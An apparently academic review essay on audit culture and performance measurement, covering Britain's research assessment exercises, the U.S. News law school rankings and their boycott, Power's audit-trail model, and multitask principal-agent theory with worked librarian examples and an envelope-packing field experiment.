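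Other academics reached similar conclusions from their own experience of being audited. *Auditing as the eternal present* (2002), for example, calls quality assurance "the triumph of method over purpose". But ten such accounts are weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because the writers share a profession and a grievance. Maltby's complaint about senior professionals who resent being answerable applies here with some force. None of these accounts compares an audited university with a similar one that was not audited, and few give much space to students or taxpayers, who might have benefited from the audits.

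Universities also resisted audit more successfully than this literature might suggest. Times Higher Education's *Audit's deep confusion* reports that the national quality council had hoped audit would push universities to limit their teachers' autonomy. But the council's auditors found that Exeter and Sheffield had, if anything, devolved more decisions than before. The auditors also criticised Exeter for questioning the value of its own teaching committee.

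Shore and Wright have since applied the idea of "audit culture" far beyond universities. *Audit Culture* (Shore and Wright, 2024) uses it for any setting in which the principles and techniques of financial accounting have become a dominant part of how people organise society, with chapters on health care and the big accountancy firms. Their 2015 article includes an internal report by a General Motors engineer, who estimated that deaths in fuel fires would cost the company $2.40 a car in compensation, while a safer fuel tank would cost $8.59. But no outsider was checking the company's work, and no indicator had displaced its purpose. If audit culture includes every decision people make with numbers, it becomes as hard to test as Power's undefined "audit".

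### How research assessment changed research

The RAE is a better test because its effects on universities can be compared with its rules. *Measurements and Distortions* (Wright, 2008) reviewed the academic studies and official inquiries. Panels of academics graded each department on a seven-point scale, and the funding councils used the grades to allocate money. The results determined 14 per cent of the councils' research budget in 1986, 30 per cent in 1989 and 100 per cent from 1992. Teaching money continued to follow student numbers regardless of teaching assessment scores, so for most departments the research grade was the only result that could secure or ruin their finances.

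The first exercise considered everything that each academic had published, which rewarded quantity. From 1996 the panels asked for each person's four best pieces, which removed the reward for a fifth article but created a problem for anyone who had spent the period on one large book. Academics divided a single piece of research into several thin articles, a practice known as salami-slicing, or rushed into print before they had finished analysing their results. Some published nearly the same article twice under different titles.

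Managers had to decide whom to submit, because a department's income depended on both its grade and the number of people it entered. If, for example, the rate were £10,000 per researcher at grade 4 and £15,000 at grade 5, a department that entered all 20 of its staff and got a 4 would earn £200,000. If it could get a 5 by entering only its best 14, it would earn £210,000, although nobody's research had improved. Universities called this "cutting off the tail". They had to guess at the sums because the councils did not announce the rates in advance. Staff who were left out became "not research active" and took on more teaching, and Wright reports that few people recovered from the label. Universities submitted 64 per cent of their male academics but only 46 per cent of the women.

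A university could also buy a better grade. Liverpool appointed 40 "star" professors and spent £1 million on teaching support so that existing staff could concentrate on research. The teaching support may have led to some new research, but hiring a professor from another British university mostly transfers credit for research from one university to the other.

Some of the harm was to work that the panels did not count. Departments gave undergraduate teaching to doctoral students and part-time lecturers so that permanent staff could publish. Some universities told academics to stop reviewing articles for journals, which Wright could confirm from experience as an editor. These universities were telling staff to submit more papers while withdrawing the reviewers that journals needed to judge them.

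Expert judgement, and not only crude numbers, can evidently distort conduct when enough money depends on it. The RAE's panels read the work, and academics generally respected their judgement. In a 2006 union survey of 1,500 academics, 87 per cent thought the RAE had negative effects on research, but 81 per cent opposed replacing it with metrics. The English funding council conceded that any assessment of such importance "will distort the very thing it intends to measure".

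The RAE's indicators clearly reshaped universities, but some of the harm may have had other causes. The share of young people at university rose from 15 per cent in the 1980s to nearly 50 per cent in 2007, while government funding per student fell by 40 per cent in the 20 years to 1997. Those changes could have produced overwork and casual teaching without any research assessment. Salami-slicing may also have had other causes, since Wright cites a study of American academics who felt a similar pressure to publish. The evidence for the RAE's influence is strongest where behaviour matched its particular rules. Universities had little other reason to label people "not research active", or to rearrange interdisciplinary departments to fit the RAE's subject panels.

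### Whether the research improved

Academics spend public money, and some used to do very little work for it. An academic writing in the London Review of Books admitted that universities had gone easy on their "drones" and credited the government's new curiosity with a "bracing effect". Shore and Wright themselves describe measurement and audit as "extremely effective in raising productivity".

The share of submitted researchers who worked in departments with one of the top two grades also rose, from 31 per cent in 1996 to 55 per cent in 2001. The panels asked 290 overseas experts to check their top grades, and the experts rejected only nine grades. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the panels had simply become more generous, and it is the best evidence in Wright's review that research improved.

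Higher ratings in the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) do not show that assessment improved research. Leaving out weaker researchers raises the percentage rated highly, because those left out are not counted. Heads of department in a study of the 1992 exercise suspected that improvements were partly presentational or would have happened anyway. Two senior academics told a parliamentary committee that game-playing explained the rise in ratings. A convincing test would compare research in Britain and similar countries before and after each introduced assessment. Hong Kong adopted a version of the RAE in 1993 and New Zealand a related system in 2003, and these different starting dates would help with the comparison.

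Bruce Charlton compared Britain with the United States and concluded that the RAE had encouraged safe, incremental science at the expense of revolutionary work. By Charlton's count, Britain had nine Nobel laureates between 1987 and 2006 and the United States had 126, although Britain had earlier won more per head. The argument is weak, though Wright gives it considerable weight, because Nobel committees often reward discoveries decades after scientists make them, so many of these prizes were for work that predated the first RAE. The fuller version appeared in *Medical Hypotheses*, and *Audit, accountability, quality and all that* (Charlton, 2002) identifies Charlton as that journal's editor-in-chief. The more modest worry, that researchers avoid projects which may produce nothing before the next deadline, is plausible and rests on evidence to a parliamentary inquiry.

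High RAE grades became common, as upper seconds had. By 2001, 80 per cent of the researchers submitted were in departments with one of the top three grades, so the grades no longer helped the councils much in deciding where to concentrate their money. Paying every department at the old rate for its new grade would have cost another £206 million, but the government offered £30 million. The councils protected funding for the top two grades, cut the rate for grade 4 and stopped basic research funding for departments below it, so some departments lost money even though their grade had improved. For the 2008 exercise, the panels replaced the single grade with a profile showing how much of a department's work reached each level, which restored some of the lost distinctions.

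Defenders can fairly ask what would replace such an exercise. The funding councils put their own direct costs at £5.6 million in 2001 and estimated that universities had spent £30–37 million on the 1996 round, though nobody could say how much staff time it had taken. The councils were distributing over £1 billion a year for research by 2004. Citation counts would be cheaper, but when the physicist Nigel Glover checked the commercial database the government proposed to use, he found that 37 per cent of his citations were missing.

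The funding bodies replaced the RAE with the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which they ran in 2014 and 2021. They kept expert panels and added marks for impact outside universities. This answered the complaint that the RAE had discouraged applied work, but it also gave some university staff the new job of gathering evidence of impact. In 2021 universities had to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research, with an average of 2.5 publications a person instead of four. This made it harder to leave out weaker researchers, although a university could still move people to teaching-only contracts.

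The next REF is due in 2029. The research environment counted for 15 per cent of the marks in 2021. For 2029, the funding bodies first proposed 25 per cent for a broader assessment of people, culture and environment, then settled on 20 per cent. By giving this part of the assessment more marks, they want to reward universities for treating researchers well, as well as for what the researchers publish.

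## Why people keep producing indicators they criticise: law school rankings and the audit trail

British universities had to take research assessment seriously because their government funding depended on their grades. U.S. News & World Report, by contrast, is a media company with no authority over the American law schools it has ranked every year since 1990. Many deans despised the ranking. The politics site Good Authority recalled in 2022 that one dean had compared it to a cockroach infestation and another had joked about al-Qaeda targeting the company. Yet the deans kept sending in their data and ran their schools with the results in mind.

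### Reactivity

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder tried to explain why people keep producing indicators they criticise. Their *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) used the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because they are being measured. Their *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other staff. The sample leaned towards administrators and prestigious schools. In a review of the book, VanZandt (2017) points out that only 33 of the interviewees were faculty members, and that the researchers interviewed people from top-tier schools twice as often as people from bottom-tier ones.

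Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind reactivity. One is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. At the time of the research, U.S. News based 40 per cent of a school's total score on its reputation, 25 per cent on its selectivity in admissions, 20 per cent on its graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 per cent on its resources.

Suppose school A scores 60 out of 100 for reputation, 70 for selectivity, 90 for jobs and 50 for resources. With those weights, its total is 67.0. School B scores 70, 72, 70 and 46, for a total of 66.9. An applicant who mainly wants a job should prefer A by a wide margin, and one who wants a famous name should prefer B. The ranking hides both facts by simply placing A one place above B. B's dean can see that one more point for selectivity would raise the school's total to 67.15, above A's. The easiest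 way to gain that point may be to reject more applicants.

The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, Merton's term for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Two equally good schools might be ranked 24th and 26th because of noise in the data. If better applicants then choose the higher one and employers recruit there, the schools will no longer be equal a few years later. The reputation score can also reinforce earlier rankings, because U.S. News gets it by surveying academics and practising lawyers, who cannot know some 200 schools well and may fall back on what they remember of last year's ranking.

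Applicants, schools and employers all seem to act on the rankings. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), found that rankings affected the admission decisions of both applicants and schools. VanZandt reports that leading law firms screened applicants mainly by the rank of their school, and that federal judges used it to choose their clerks. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* argues that most people would have named Harvard as the best American law school before U.S. News began putting Yale first. This is only an opinion, but it illustrates how rankings can shape the reputations they are meant to measure.

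### Admissions, budgets and jobs

U.S. News measured selectivity partly by the median score of a school's new students on the LSAT, the standard entrance test. Admissions officers told Espeland and Sauder that they felt pressure to choose applicants with high scores over those with lower scores but other strengths. Some schools also raised their figures without changing who they taught, by moving weaker applicants into part-time programmes, admitting transfer students after their first year (when their test scores did not count towards the entering class), or encouraging applications from people they intended to reject.

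Law schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose test scores would raise the school's median. The ranking formula also counted spending per student as a resource, so a school that found a way to teach equally well for less money would have lost points.

Careers offices are perhaps the clearest case of indicators reshaping work. Many of the staff had taken the job to counsel students and build contacts with employers. Once the share of graduates in work counted towards the ranking, they spent much of their time tracking down former students to ask if they had jobs. Suppose a school has 200 graduates, of whom 170 are known to be working, 10 are known to be unemployed and 20 have not replied. If the school has to count those 20 as unemployed, its employment rate is 85 per cent. A careers officer who reaches all 20 and finds that 16 have jobs raises the rate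 to 93 per cent without having helped anyone find work. Staff had reason to worry about such figures. Espeland and Sauder met a careers officer whose school had fired her the day before, after it fell two places in the ranking.

The calls had some value, since 93 per cent is the more accurate figure and applicants deserve to know it. The harm is that they took time the officer might have spent on counselling. Merit scholarships are similar, because they help the students who win them but leave less money for poor students.

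The interviews are good evidence that the ranking changed how people worked. Many administrators described conduct that reflected badly on them and tied it to particular parts of the formula, which makes it less likely that they were just blaming U.S. News for decisions they would have made anyway. The evidence of harm is weaker. U.S. News ranked every accredited school, so the researchers had no unranked schools for comparison, and VanZandt notes that the book contains little on whether students learned less.

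### Why no dean could stop

When *Good Authority* asked why unhappy schools had not withdrawn, Espeland and Sauder answered that several had tried in the early years and had dropped sharply in the ranking. U.S. News estimated any data a school withheld, and its estimates were usually unfavourable. A school that fell in the ranking faced angry students and alumni, and it might lose applicants and possibly its dean.

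This explanation doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. A dean can think the ranking is worthless, know that every other dean agrees, and still send in the figures, because a school that withdraws alone drops in the ranking while its rivals move up. If all the schools withdrew together, none would lose. Dental schools had refused to supply U.S. News with data, and *Engines of Anxiety* recommended that law schools do the same. In 2017 VanZandt, who teaches law, called this a hollow choice because no school would risk the drop.

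Espeland and Sauder also found that people judged themselves and others by the rankings, which fear does not explain. Applicants took a rejection from a "first-tier" school as a verdict on themselves. Staff and alumni found it hard to separate their own worth from their school's rank, and people who criticised the ranking could still take pride in a good result. Faculties that complained about U.S. News hired new colleagues from the schools it ranked highest. Organisations often decouple audits from their real work, but in a 2009 article on the "discipline" of rankings, Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools could not do this with the ranking, partly because having to keep watching figures such as job placements made them more involved in it.

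### The boycott

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first in every annual *U.S. News* ranking, announced that it would withdraw from the rankings. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called them "profoundly flawed". According to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*, the schools that withdrew objected that the formula penalised schools whose graduates went into public-interest work or further study, and encouraged schools to award aid for test scores instead of need.

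Harvard and Berkeley followed within days. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* counted 42 schools by 10 February 2023, and the total eventually passed 60. Espeland and Sauder had predicted that withdrawal would be much harder for schools outside the elite. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking* reports that 12 of the 14 most prestigious schools joined. Given the total, roughly a quarter of the other schools did.

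The ranking survived because U.S. News stopped needing the schools' help. In *The New U.S. News Rankings*, Lat had urged the company to rely on reputation surveys, which it could run itself, and on public data, such as the figures law schools must report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association (ABA). U.S. News did so. It also changed how it counted fellowships that schools such as Yale fund for graduates doing public-interest work. A company letter quoted in ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* said that addressing other complaints, including those about need-based aid and diversity, would take "additional time and collaboration". Gerken replied that seeing how U.S. News made its decisions had "only cemented" Yale's refusal to take part. Yale still came first in the next ranking, tied with Stanford.

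The new U.S. News method puts more emphasis on employment and on bar passage, the share of graduates who pass the licensing exam, according to The American Bazaar. These are closer to what most students want from a law school than the number of books in its library, which used to count. But the leading schools have almost identical results. In a class of 300, three graduates without jobs lower the employment rate by one percentage point, which may be enough to move a school several places. The employment rate can be an excellent measure of whether a school does its job and still be a poor way to rank the best schools, just as upper second degrees became less useful to employers once most applicants had one.

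In April 2026 Yale lost first place in the U.S. News law school ranking for the first time. Stanford now holds it alone, with Yale and Chicago tied for second (Above the Law, *End of an Era*, 2026). Cornell rose five places to 13th, while Georgetown fell to 18th. An earlier Above the Law column, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025), blamed the law schools' boycott and the changes that followed for ruining a ranking that had once served a purpose. In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*, Muller said the ranking should still matter "at least a little bit" because it sorts schools into rough tiers, even if the exact positions mean little.

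An indicator can survive a boycott by many of the institutions it measures. The law school ranking did because applicants and employers kept reading it and the schools could not withhold the data from the American Bar Association. Insiders' criticism probably matters more when only they can supply the figures and readers have an alternative to the indicator.

### From records to habits

Fear of falling behind explains why schools supply what U.S. News asks for, but it doesn't explain as well why organisations often produce more records than anyone demands, or why people who once mocked an indicator end up promoting it. Power's book left this problem open, and he took it up in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, which a management journal accepted in 2019.

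Power's answer starts with the audit trail, which in bookkeeping is the chain of documents that lets an auditor trace a figure in the accounts back to the original receipt. He extended the term to any process that turns records of work into a statement about performance.

An audit trail begins with what Michael Power called "primary traces", the first records of an action. A nurse ticks a box after washing her hands, or a student fills in a questionnaire about a lecture. These records have to be simple and standardised because somebody will want to add them to thousands of others. The questionnaire therefore leaves out nearly everything about the lecture, and the student usually knows this.

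Someone then combines the traces into an account of the whole organisation, such as "87 per cent of our students are satisfied". Others may condense this further into a score and rank the organisation against its rivals. Researchers had studied rankings and published accounts at length, but Power thought they had neglected how people make the traces behind those accounts from day to day.

In the remaining part of the model, people who repeatedly record traces of their work become more willing to do so as a result, and they come to treat the resulting accounts as plain facts. Power calls this quality of the accounts "facticity". It has little to do with accuracy, so a bad measure can have it too. Many academics are pleased when their citation counts go up, even though they know the counts are a crude guide to the value of research.

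### Push and pull

Power describes a conflict inside each person between two forces. "Push" is the resistance people feel when a form reduces their work to something cruder or clashes with their idea of themselves as professionals. This attitude need not lead to organised protest. "Pull" is the attraction of seeing one's performance confirmed in a form that others recognise. A number simplifies a confusing job, and people can take it as a sign that they are good at it.

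When a requirement is new, push is much stronger than pull, and people comply because they must. They see the figures as an imposed convention, criticise them openly, and often keep them separate from their real work.

The organisation then makes record-keeping routine by buying software, appointing staff and setting deadlines, so the records take up more of everyone's week. People can still criticise the records, but doing so constantly is tiring and may endanger their jobs. They start to ask for better indicators instead of none, and become part of the system by helping to improve it.

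At the last stage, people produce the records out of habit. To them, the account now seems to be performance itself, and they carry the method into areas where no regulator has asked for it. This resembles surrogation, in which people mistake a measure for the goal, but Power also claims that recording spreads because people who have accepted the method look for more things to record.

The core proposition is that the more people produce an audit trail, the more factual its accounts seem and the more willing they become to reproduce and extend it, even when they have evidence that it is damaging what they value. Power expects this habit to form around audit trails in general, rather than any one measure. For example, a university might abolish a discredited survey while its managers still believe that every aim needs some measure built from records.

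### The thank-you email

Power illustrates the model with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A chief executive emails a university researcher to say her published work helped him improve his company's management. She is proud of the message but does nothing with it.

Her university then has to report on the impact of its research outside academia, and she realises the email could serve as evidence. She believes in research driven by curiosity, and she thinks its benefits reach society indirectly, including through teaching, in ways that no report on "impact" could capture. But her dean strongly encourages her to write a case study, so she builds one around the email.

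A newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps her. To her surprise, the outside assessors give the case study their highest score, which helps the university's ranking. The dean congratulates her, privately tells her he shares her misgivings, and collects a bonus for the result. Colleagues start calling her an "impactful" researcher and ask her how to become one.

By the end she advises the university on its impact strategy. Such emails began as a private kindness, but she and the colleagues she advises now seek them from people who use their research. She edits and files them in case an inspector asks.

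Power had himself been the subject of an impact case study. The story is persuasive because each step is small and the researcher never has to decide that she was wrong. But it would be just as plausible if her habits of mind never changed, since she gains status, the dean gains money, and the impact officer's job depends on a supply of case studies. An ambitious person who privately thought the exercise absurd might behave the same way.

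### When the process stalls, speeds up or does good

Power does not expect everyone to reach the last stage. People may never come to see the account as factual if they rarely make the records, or if the new records compete with an established way of judging performance. For example, when a bank must suddenly demonstrate a "good culture", its traders may fill in the forms without changing how they work.

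Resistance is likely to be weakest where recording is part of the work. Airline pilots tick off a checklist before take-off, which also leaves a record that someone can inspect later. Pilots normally design these lists themselves and use them to fly safely, so they have little reason to resent a longer one. Researchers, by contrast, have to do their research and then separately gather evidence of its impact.

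Power suggests that several other conditions speed up the process. People who rate restaurants or track their own health may object less to being rated at work. Fear of blame makes people keep more detailed records than the rules require. American companies, for example, documented their internal controls in far more detail than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act demanded. Specialists with influence inside an organisation also help spread the habit. Risk managers and compliance officers often have that influence because directors worry about their own legal responsibilities. A diversity officer whose job amounts to half a day of training a year, by contrast, may have only attendance certificates as evidence of the work and little power to ask for more.

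Power also departs from much of the literature on the audit society, including some of his own earlier work, by arguing that the same process can serve a good purpose. Sustainability or care for students may remain a slogan until somebody records something about it. A student satisfaction score is crude and may push teachers towards whatever pleases students in the short run, but it also gives managers a reason to act on complaints they might otherwise ignore. Power makes a similar case for Sarbanes-Oxley, which companies first treated as a box-ticking exercise. In his view, it eventually made people see that internal controls matter. People have to express any value in routines to put it into practice, and those routines may distort it. He calls such values "at risk" rather than doomed.

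This correction is sensible, but it weakens the model as an explanation of harm. If audit trails can either promote a value or subvert it, we can't tell which is happening from people's growing readiness to produce them, so someone still has to check whether students are better taught.

### How much of the model is established

The article contains no new data. Its account of how organisations react to new demands draws on existing studies of doctors, banks, universities and law schools. The interviews with law school staff support the idea that an indicator can repel and attract people at once. Power conjectures that repetition itself changes people, so that attraction gradually overcomes repulsion. Most of the studies he cites could show only that critics and enthusiasts exist in the same organisation. Showing that critics become enthusiasts would require following the same people for years.

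Other processes could produce the same pattern. Critics may leave, and the university may replace them with people who have always worked with impact reports. Critics who stay may learn to keep quiet because, as Power writes, continued criticism may put a person's job at risk. In either case, there would be fewer complaints and more records without anyone having changed their mind.

Power admits that critical reflection seems unlikely to disappear entirely and that the model may focus too much on individuals. He presents his propositions as testable, but he also writes that a setting without any of his favourable conditions is difficult to imagine, and that a single failed audit trail would not necessarily undermine the general habit. If every abolished indicator counts as the loss of only one example while the habit continues unobserved, no observation could refute him.

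The law school boycott is a rough test of Power's model, but a fairer one than the earlier interviews, because he built the model partly on those interviews and the boycott came later. By 2022 the schools had been ranked annually for more than thirty years. If repetition wears down resistance, they should have been among the least likely institutions to rebel, yet more than 60 of them did. Power could answer that they accepted measurement in general and objected only to one formula, since many of their complaints were about what U.S. News counted. That would place them at the model's middle stage, where people want better indicators, though after three decades they might have been expected to be past it. Yale's refusal to return when U.S. News offered reforms looks more like outright rejection. However, it was deans who announced the boycott, and the habits of the careers and admissions staff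 who handle the figures every day may have changed in the way Power expects.

A better test would separate habit from reward. A health service could randomly assign 20 wards to record a new measure of patient comfort every day and another 20 to record it once a quarter, with the same consequences for a bad result. After three years it would abolish the requirement and promise that nobody would look at the figures again. If Power's core proposition is right, nurses on the daily wards should then find the measure more convincing than nurses on the quarterly wards do, and more of them should keep recording it or propose similar measures for other parts of their work. If both groups stopped recording it immediately and thought no better of it than they had at the start, the proposition would be wrong in that case, and incentives would be enough to explain the three years of compliance.

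Power suggests that researchers could measure the share of all working time that people spend representing, reporting and evaluating performance. In the careers offices, that would mean comparing the hours staff spend tracking down graduates with the hours they spend helping students find jobs, before and after a change in the rules.

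## Economic models of people rewarded on an incomplete measure

In economists' models, an employer pays a rational worker for one part of a job, so the worker does more of that part and less of the rest. Economists can therefore explain displacement without assuming an audit culture or habits of record-keeping.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the pattern in a 1975 essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Kerr observed that society hopes professors will teach well, but universities reward them for publishing. Orphanages were meant to place children in good homes, but a director's budget and staff depended on how many children lived there, so directors had a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with objective criteria and urged organisations to reward the behaviour they actually wanted.

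That advice is hard to follow when the behaviour leaves nothing to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic analysis of what an employer should do in that case.

### Paying for half a job

Earlier models of pay covered a single task. In them, an employer who cannot watch a worker pays for results, but results depend partly on luck, so the worker wants compensation for the risk. These models implied that performance pay should be common wherever results are easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom were puzzled that so many people earn a fixed wage instead.

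They answered that most jobs have several parts, and rewarding one part draws attention away from the others. American schools were then debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The opponents said a fixed wage would be better.

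In the model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and the employer measures only some of them. She receives a fixed sum plus a set rate for each unit of the measure. In the version that Holmstrom and Milgrom use most, she cares about her total working time but not how she divides it. They also replace the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant with the assumption that people are happy to work up to a point and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

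Suppose a librarian is content to work eight hours a day. The council can measure the hours she spends lending books, because they show up as loans, but not the hours she spends helping readers with forms. The value of her day is the hours of lending multiplied by the hours of helping. On a fixed wage she divides her time as the council asks, and four hours of each give a value of 16.

Now the council pays her 2 for every hour of lending. Hours beyond eight tire her, and this burden, in the same units as her pay, is half the square of the extra hours. She keeps adding time until the burden of working a little longer would equal the pay for it, which happens at ten hours. She spends all ten on lending, since an hour of helping is just as tiring and earns nothing. The indicator rises from 4 to 10, and the value of her work falls from 16 to 0.

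She has not cheated, and she works longer than before. If she had split the ten hours evenly, the value would have been 25, but she would have earned 10 instead of 20 for the same effort. A smaller reward would not have helped, because she would have moved all her time to lending even at a rate of 0.01.

### Why the value falls to zero

The collapse is so complete partly because the example multiplies the two tasks, which makes each worthless without the other. If the value were simply the total number of hours, the bonus would raise it from 8 to 10. (Even then nobody would gain overall, because the extra hours cost the librarian exactly 2. A rate of 1 would do better, since she would work nine hours at a cost of only a half.)

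Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that a home renovation is worth nothing without the contractor's courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. The best contract then contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They point out that such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home remodelling. They acknowledge that the bonuses may also be rare because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which makes the original deadline meaningless.

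The example also assumes that the librarian doesn't mind how she divides her day. Suppose instead that she prefers four hours of each task. If she changes lending by *x* hours and helping by *y* hours, her strain is ½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*. For every two hours she adds at the lending desk, she now drops one hour of helping.

| Pay per hour of lending | Hours lending (the indicator) | Hours helping | Value |
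|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A modest reward now does some good, but a large one does harm. A council that looked only at loans would see them improve with each row of the table and could not tell when to stop raising the reward.

For a case like this, with one measured task and one unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay:

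rate = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work drives out, which is half an hour for this librarian. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work lost. The denominator reduces the rate further if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²). Without any risk, the best rate for this librarian is about 0.86. This is lower than the rate that produces the most value because it also accounts for her strain.

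The two tasks may also help each other, in which case C₁₂ is negative and rewards should be stronger. A nurse who earns a bonus for checking blood pressure is already at the bedside and can easily ask how the patient feels. Suppose lending made helping easier by as much as it makes helping harder in the table. A rate of 1.5 would then produce six hours of lending and five of helping, worth 30. So rewarding an indicator that omits something important will not necessarily do harm. The effect also depends on whether the omitted work competes with the measured work for the same person's time.

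Finally, the librarian was willing to help readers without a reward. If she had worked only for bonuses, she would have done nothing for a fixed wage, so paying her for loans would not have left the council worse off. The model predicts the most damage where people were already doing valuable work that nobody measured. This fits Power's concern about professions that had enjoyed a good deal of trust, but it also means the case for a fixed wage is weak where staff were doing very little.

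### Why past correlation is a poor guide

A measure is useful for rewarding people if the actions that raise it also raise value, a property economists call congruity. Employers often choose an indicator because it has tracked performance in the past. George Baker, in a 1992 article on incentive contracts, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in a 1994 article on performance measures, showed why this is not enough.

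Suppose that an hour of lending adds 3 to the value of a library and an hour of helping adds 4. Each task becomes more tiring the longer a librarian does it, and its burden on the librarian equals half the square of the hours spent on it. The surplus is the value of the work minus the total burden. If the council pays for loans alone, it can achieve at most 36 per cent of the surplus that would be possible if it rewarded both tasks correctly. If it pays according to the number of visitors, which rises by one for each hour of either task, it can achieve 98 per cent. Paying by visitors encourages both tasks, though it gives them equal weight when helping is worth more.

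Suppose the librarian discovers that an hour spent leading school parties in and out of the entrance adds two to the count without adding any value. The achievable share falls from 98 to 33 per cent. The council could not have predicted this from past figures, because nobody had a reason to inflate the count before it affected anyone's pay.

These percentages have a geometrical meaning. One can draw value and the measure as arrows whose directions show how much each action adds to them. Budde, an economist at the University of Bonn, defines congruity as the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which equals the share of the best possible surplus that the employer can obtain. The share is 100 per cent when the arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, which makes the measure useless as a basis for pay.

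A measure can also correlate well with value because something else affects both. A library's loans and its usefulness may both rise when the town grows, even if the easiest way to increase loans is to shorten the loan period. Conversely, a measure that fluctuates because of bad weather may correlate weakly with value and still encourage the right work.

In Baker's model, the worker knows more than the employer about when effort is worthwhile. For example, a librarian can see one morning that six people need help with benefit forms. If the council pays her by the number of loans, she will work hardest on the days when loans are easiest to increase, which may not be the days when readers most need her.

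This gives Goodhart's law a precise mechanism. Pressure breaks the relationship between an indicator and a goal when people can move the indicator without moving the goal, but had not previously bothered to. By the same mechanism, the thermostat in Davies's objection is harmless because a boiler can raise the reading only by warming the room.

Adding measures can help. *Performance Measure Congruity* applies the theory to the balanced scorecard, a set of measures meant to cover everything that creates value in a company, and proves that a formal kind of balance guarantees congruity. Ridgway's doubts about multiple measures still apply in practice, because someone has to know the right weights and every important kind of work has to affect at least one measure.

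### Weak incentives and other remedies

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should often use weak incentives or none, even when a good measure of one task is available. The council in the first example should pay her a fixed wage, regardless of the number of loans. It could still count loans to plan its shelving, provided she believed that the count would not affect her pay.

Their evidence comes from existing contracts. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a very similar company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Because a salaried manager, unlike a franchisee, would not lose money if the restaurant deteriorated and its value fell, a bonus for this month's sales might lead the manager to neglect the building and the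 restaurant's reputation. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that the companies chose their contracts for this reason or that bonuses would have harmed the restaurants they owned.

An employer can also divide the job. If one librarian did all the lending and earned a bonus, while another did all the helping on a fixed salary, the bonus would not draw effort away from helping. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, even with two identical workers, it can be best to give one the work that is easy to measure and the other the work that is hard to measure. They warn that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker can always go faster by taking less care within a single task. British universities divided work in a similar way when they gave extra teaching to staff left out of the research assessment, but the model leaves out the loss of status that this involved.

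Alternatively, the employer can restrict what else people do. Offices may ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. In the model, such bans are most useful where good work is hard to measure and reward, so a bureaucracy's rigid rules may be a sensible response to poor measurement. But rules can also displace the purpose they were meant to serve, as when Merton's officials came to value them for their own sake.

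More recent papers consider whom to hire. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that stronger rewards for a badly measured activity only encourage more gaming, and that choosing the right manager can offset the bias towards whatever is measured well. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, similarly conclude that a company pursuing both profit and social impact may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, because impact is harder to measure. A council could hire a librarian who is unusually devoted to helping people with forms, and then reward loans with less risk of losing that help. An organisation that recruits and promotes people for good figures would do the opposite.

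### A test with envelopes

Field evidence on the trade-off between quality and quantity is mixed. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) cite three studies in which quality was about the same under piece rates as under fixed pay, and others in which workers gave up quality for quantity. They also point out that the theory is hard to test. Researchers need good data on quality, but where such data exist, managers can usually get them too and reward quality directly. Studies are therefore easiest to do in workplaces where the problem is least likely to arise.

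The researchers avoided this problem by running a workplace themselves. In the summers of 2009 and 2010 they hired temporary staff through an agency for a two-day job preparing a charity's fundraising letters in Chicago. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Each had to match letters with address labels, insert the right materials and look up every address in a long list to avoid duplicates. The researchers randomly assigned 35 workers to earn $9 an hour and 31 to earn $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. They then paid staff to check every envelope for mistakes, at a cost no ordinary employer would have borne.

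The piece-rate workers packed slightly fewer envelopes, 13 an hour against 14, though this difference could easily be chance. They also made fewer mistakes, whereas the multitask theory predicts more envelopes and more mistakes. Errors in checking the address list fell from 0.49 to 0.20 per envelope, and critical errors, such as sending a letter to the wrong household, fell from 0.034 to 0.0032. The difference in lesser packing errors, 0.47 against 0.35, was not statistically significant.

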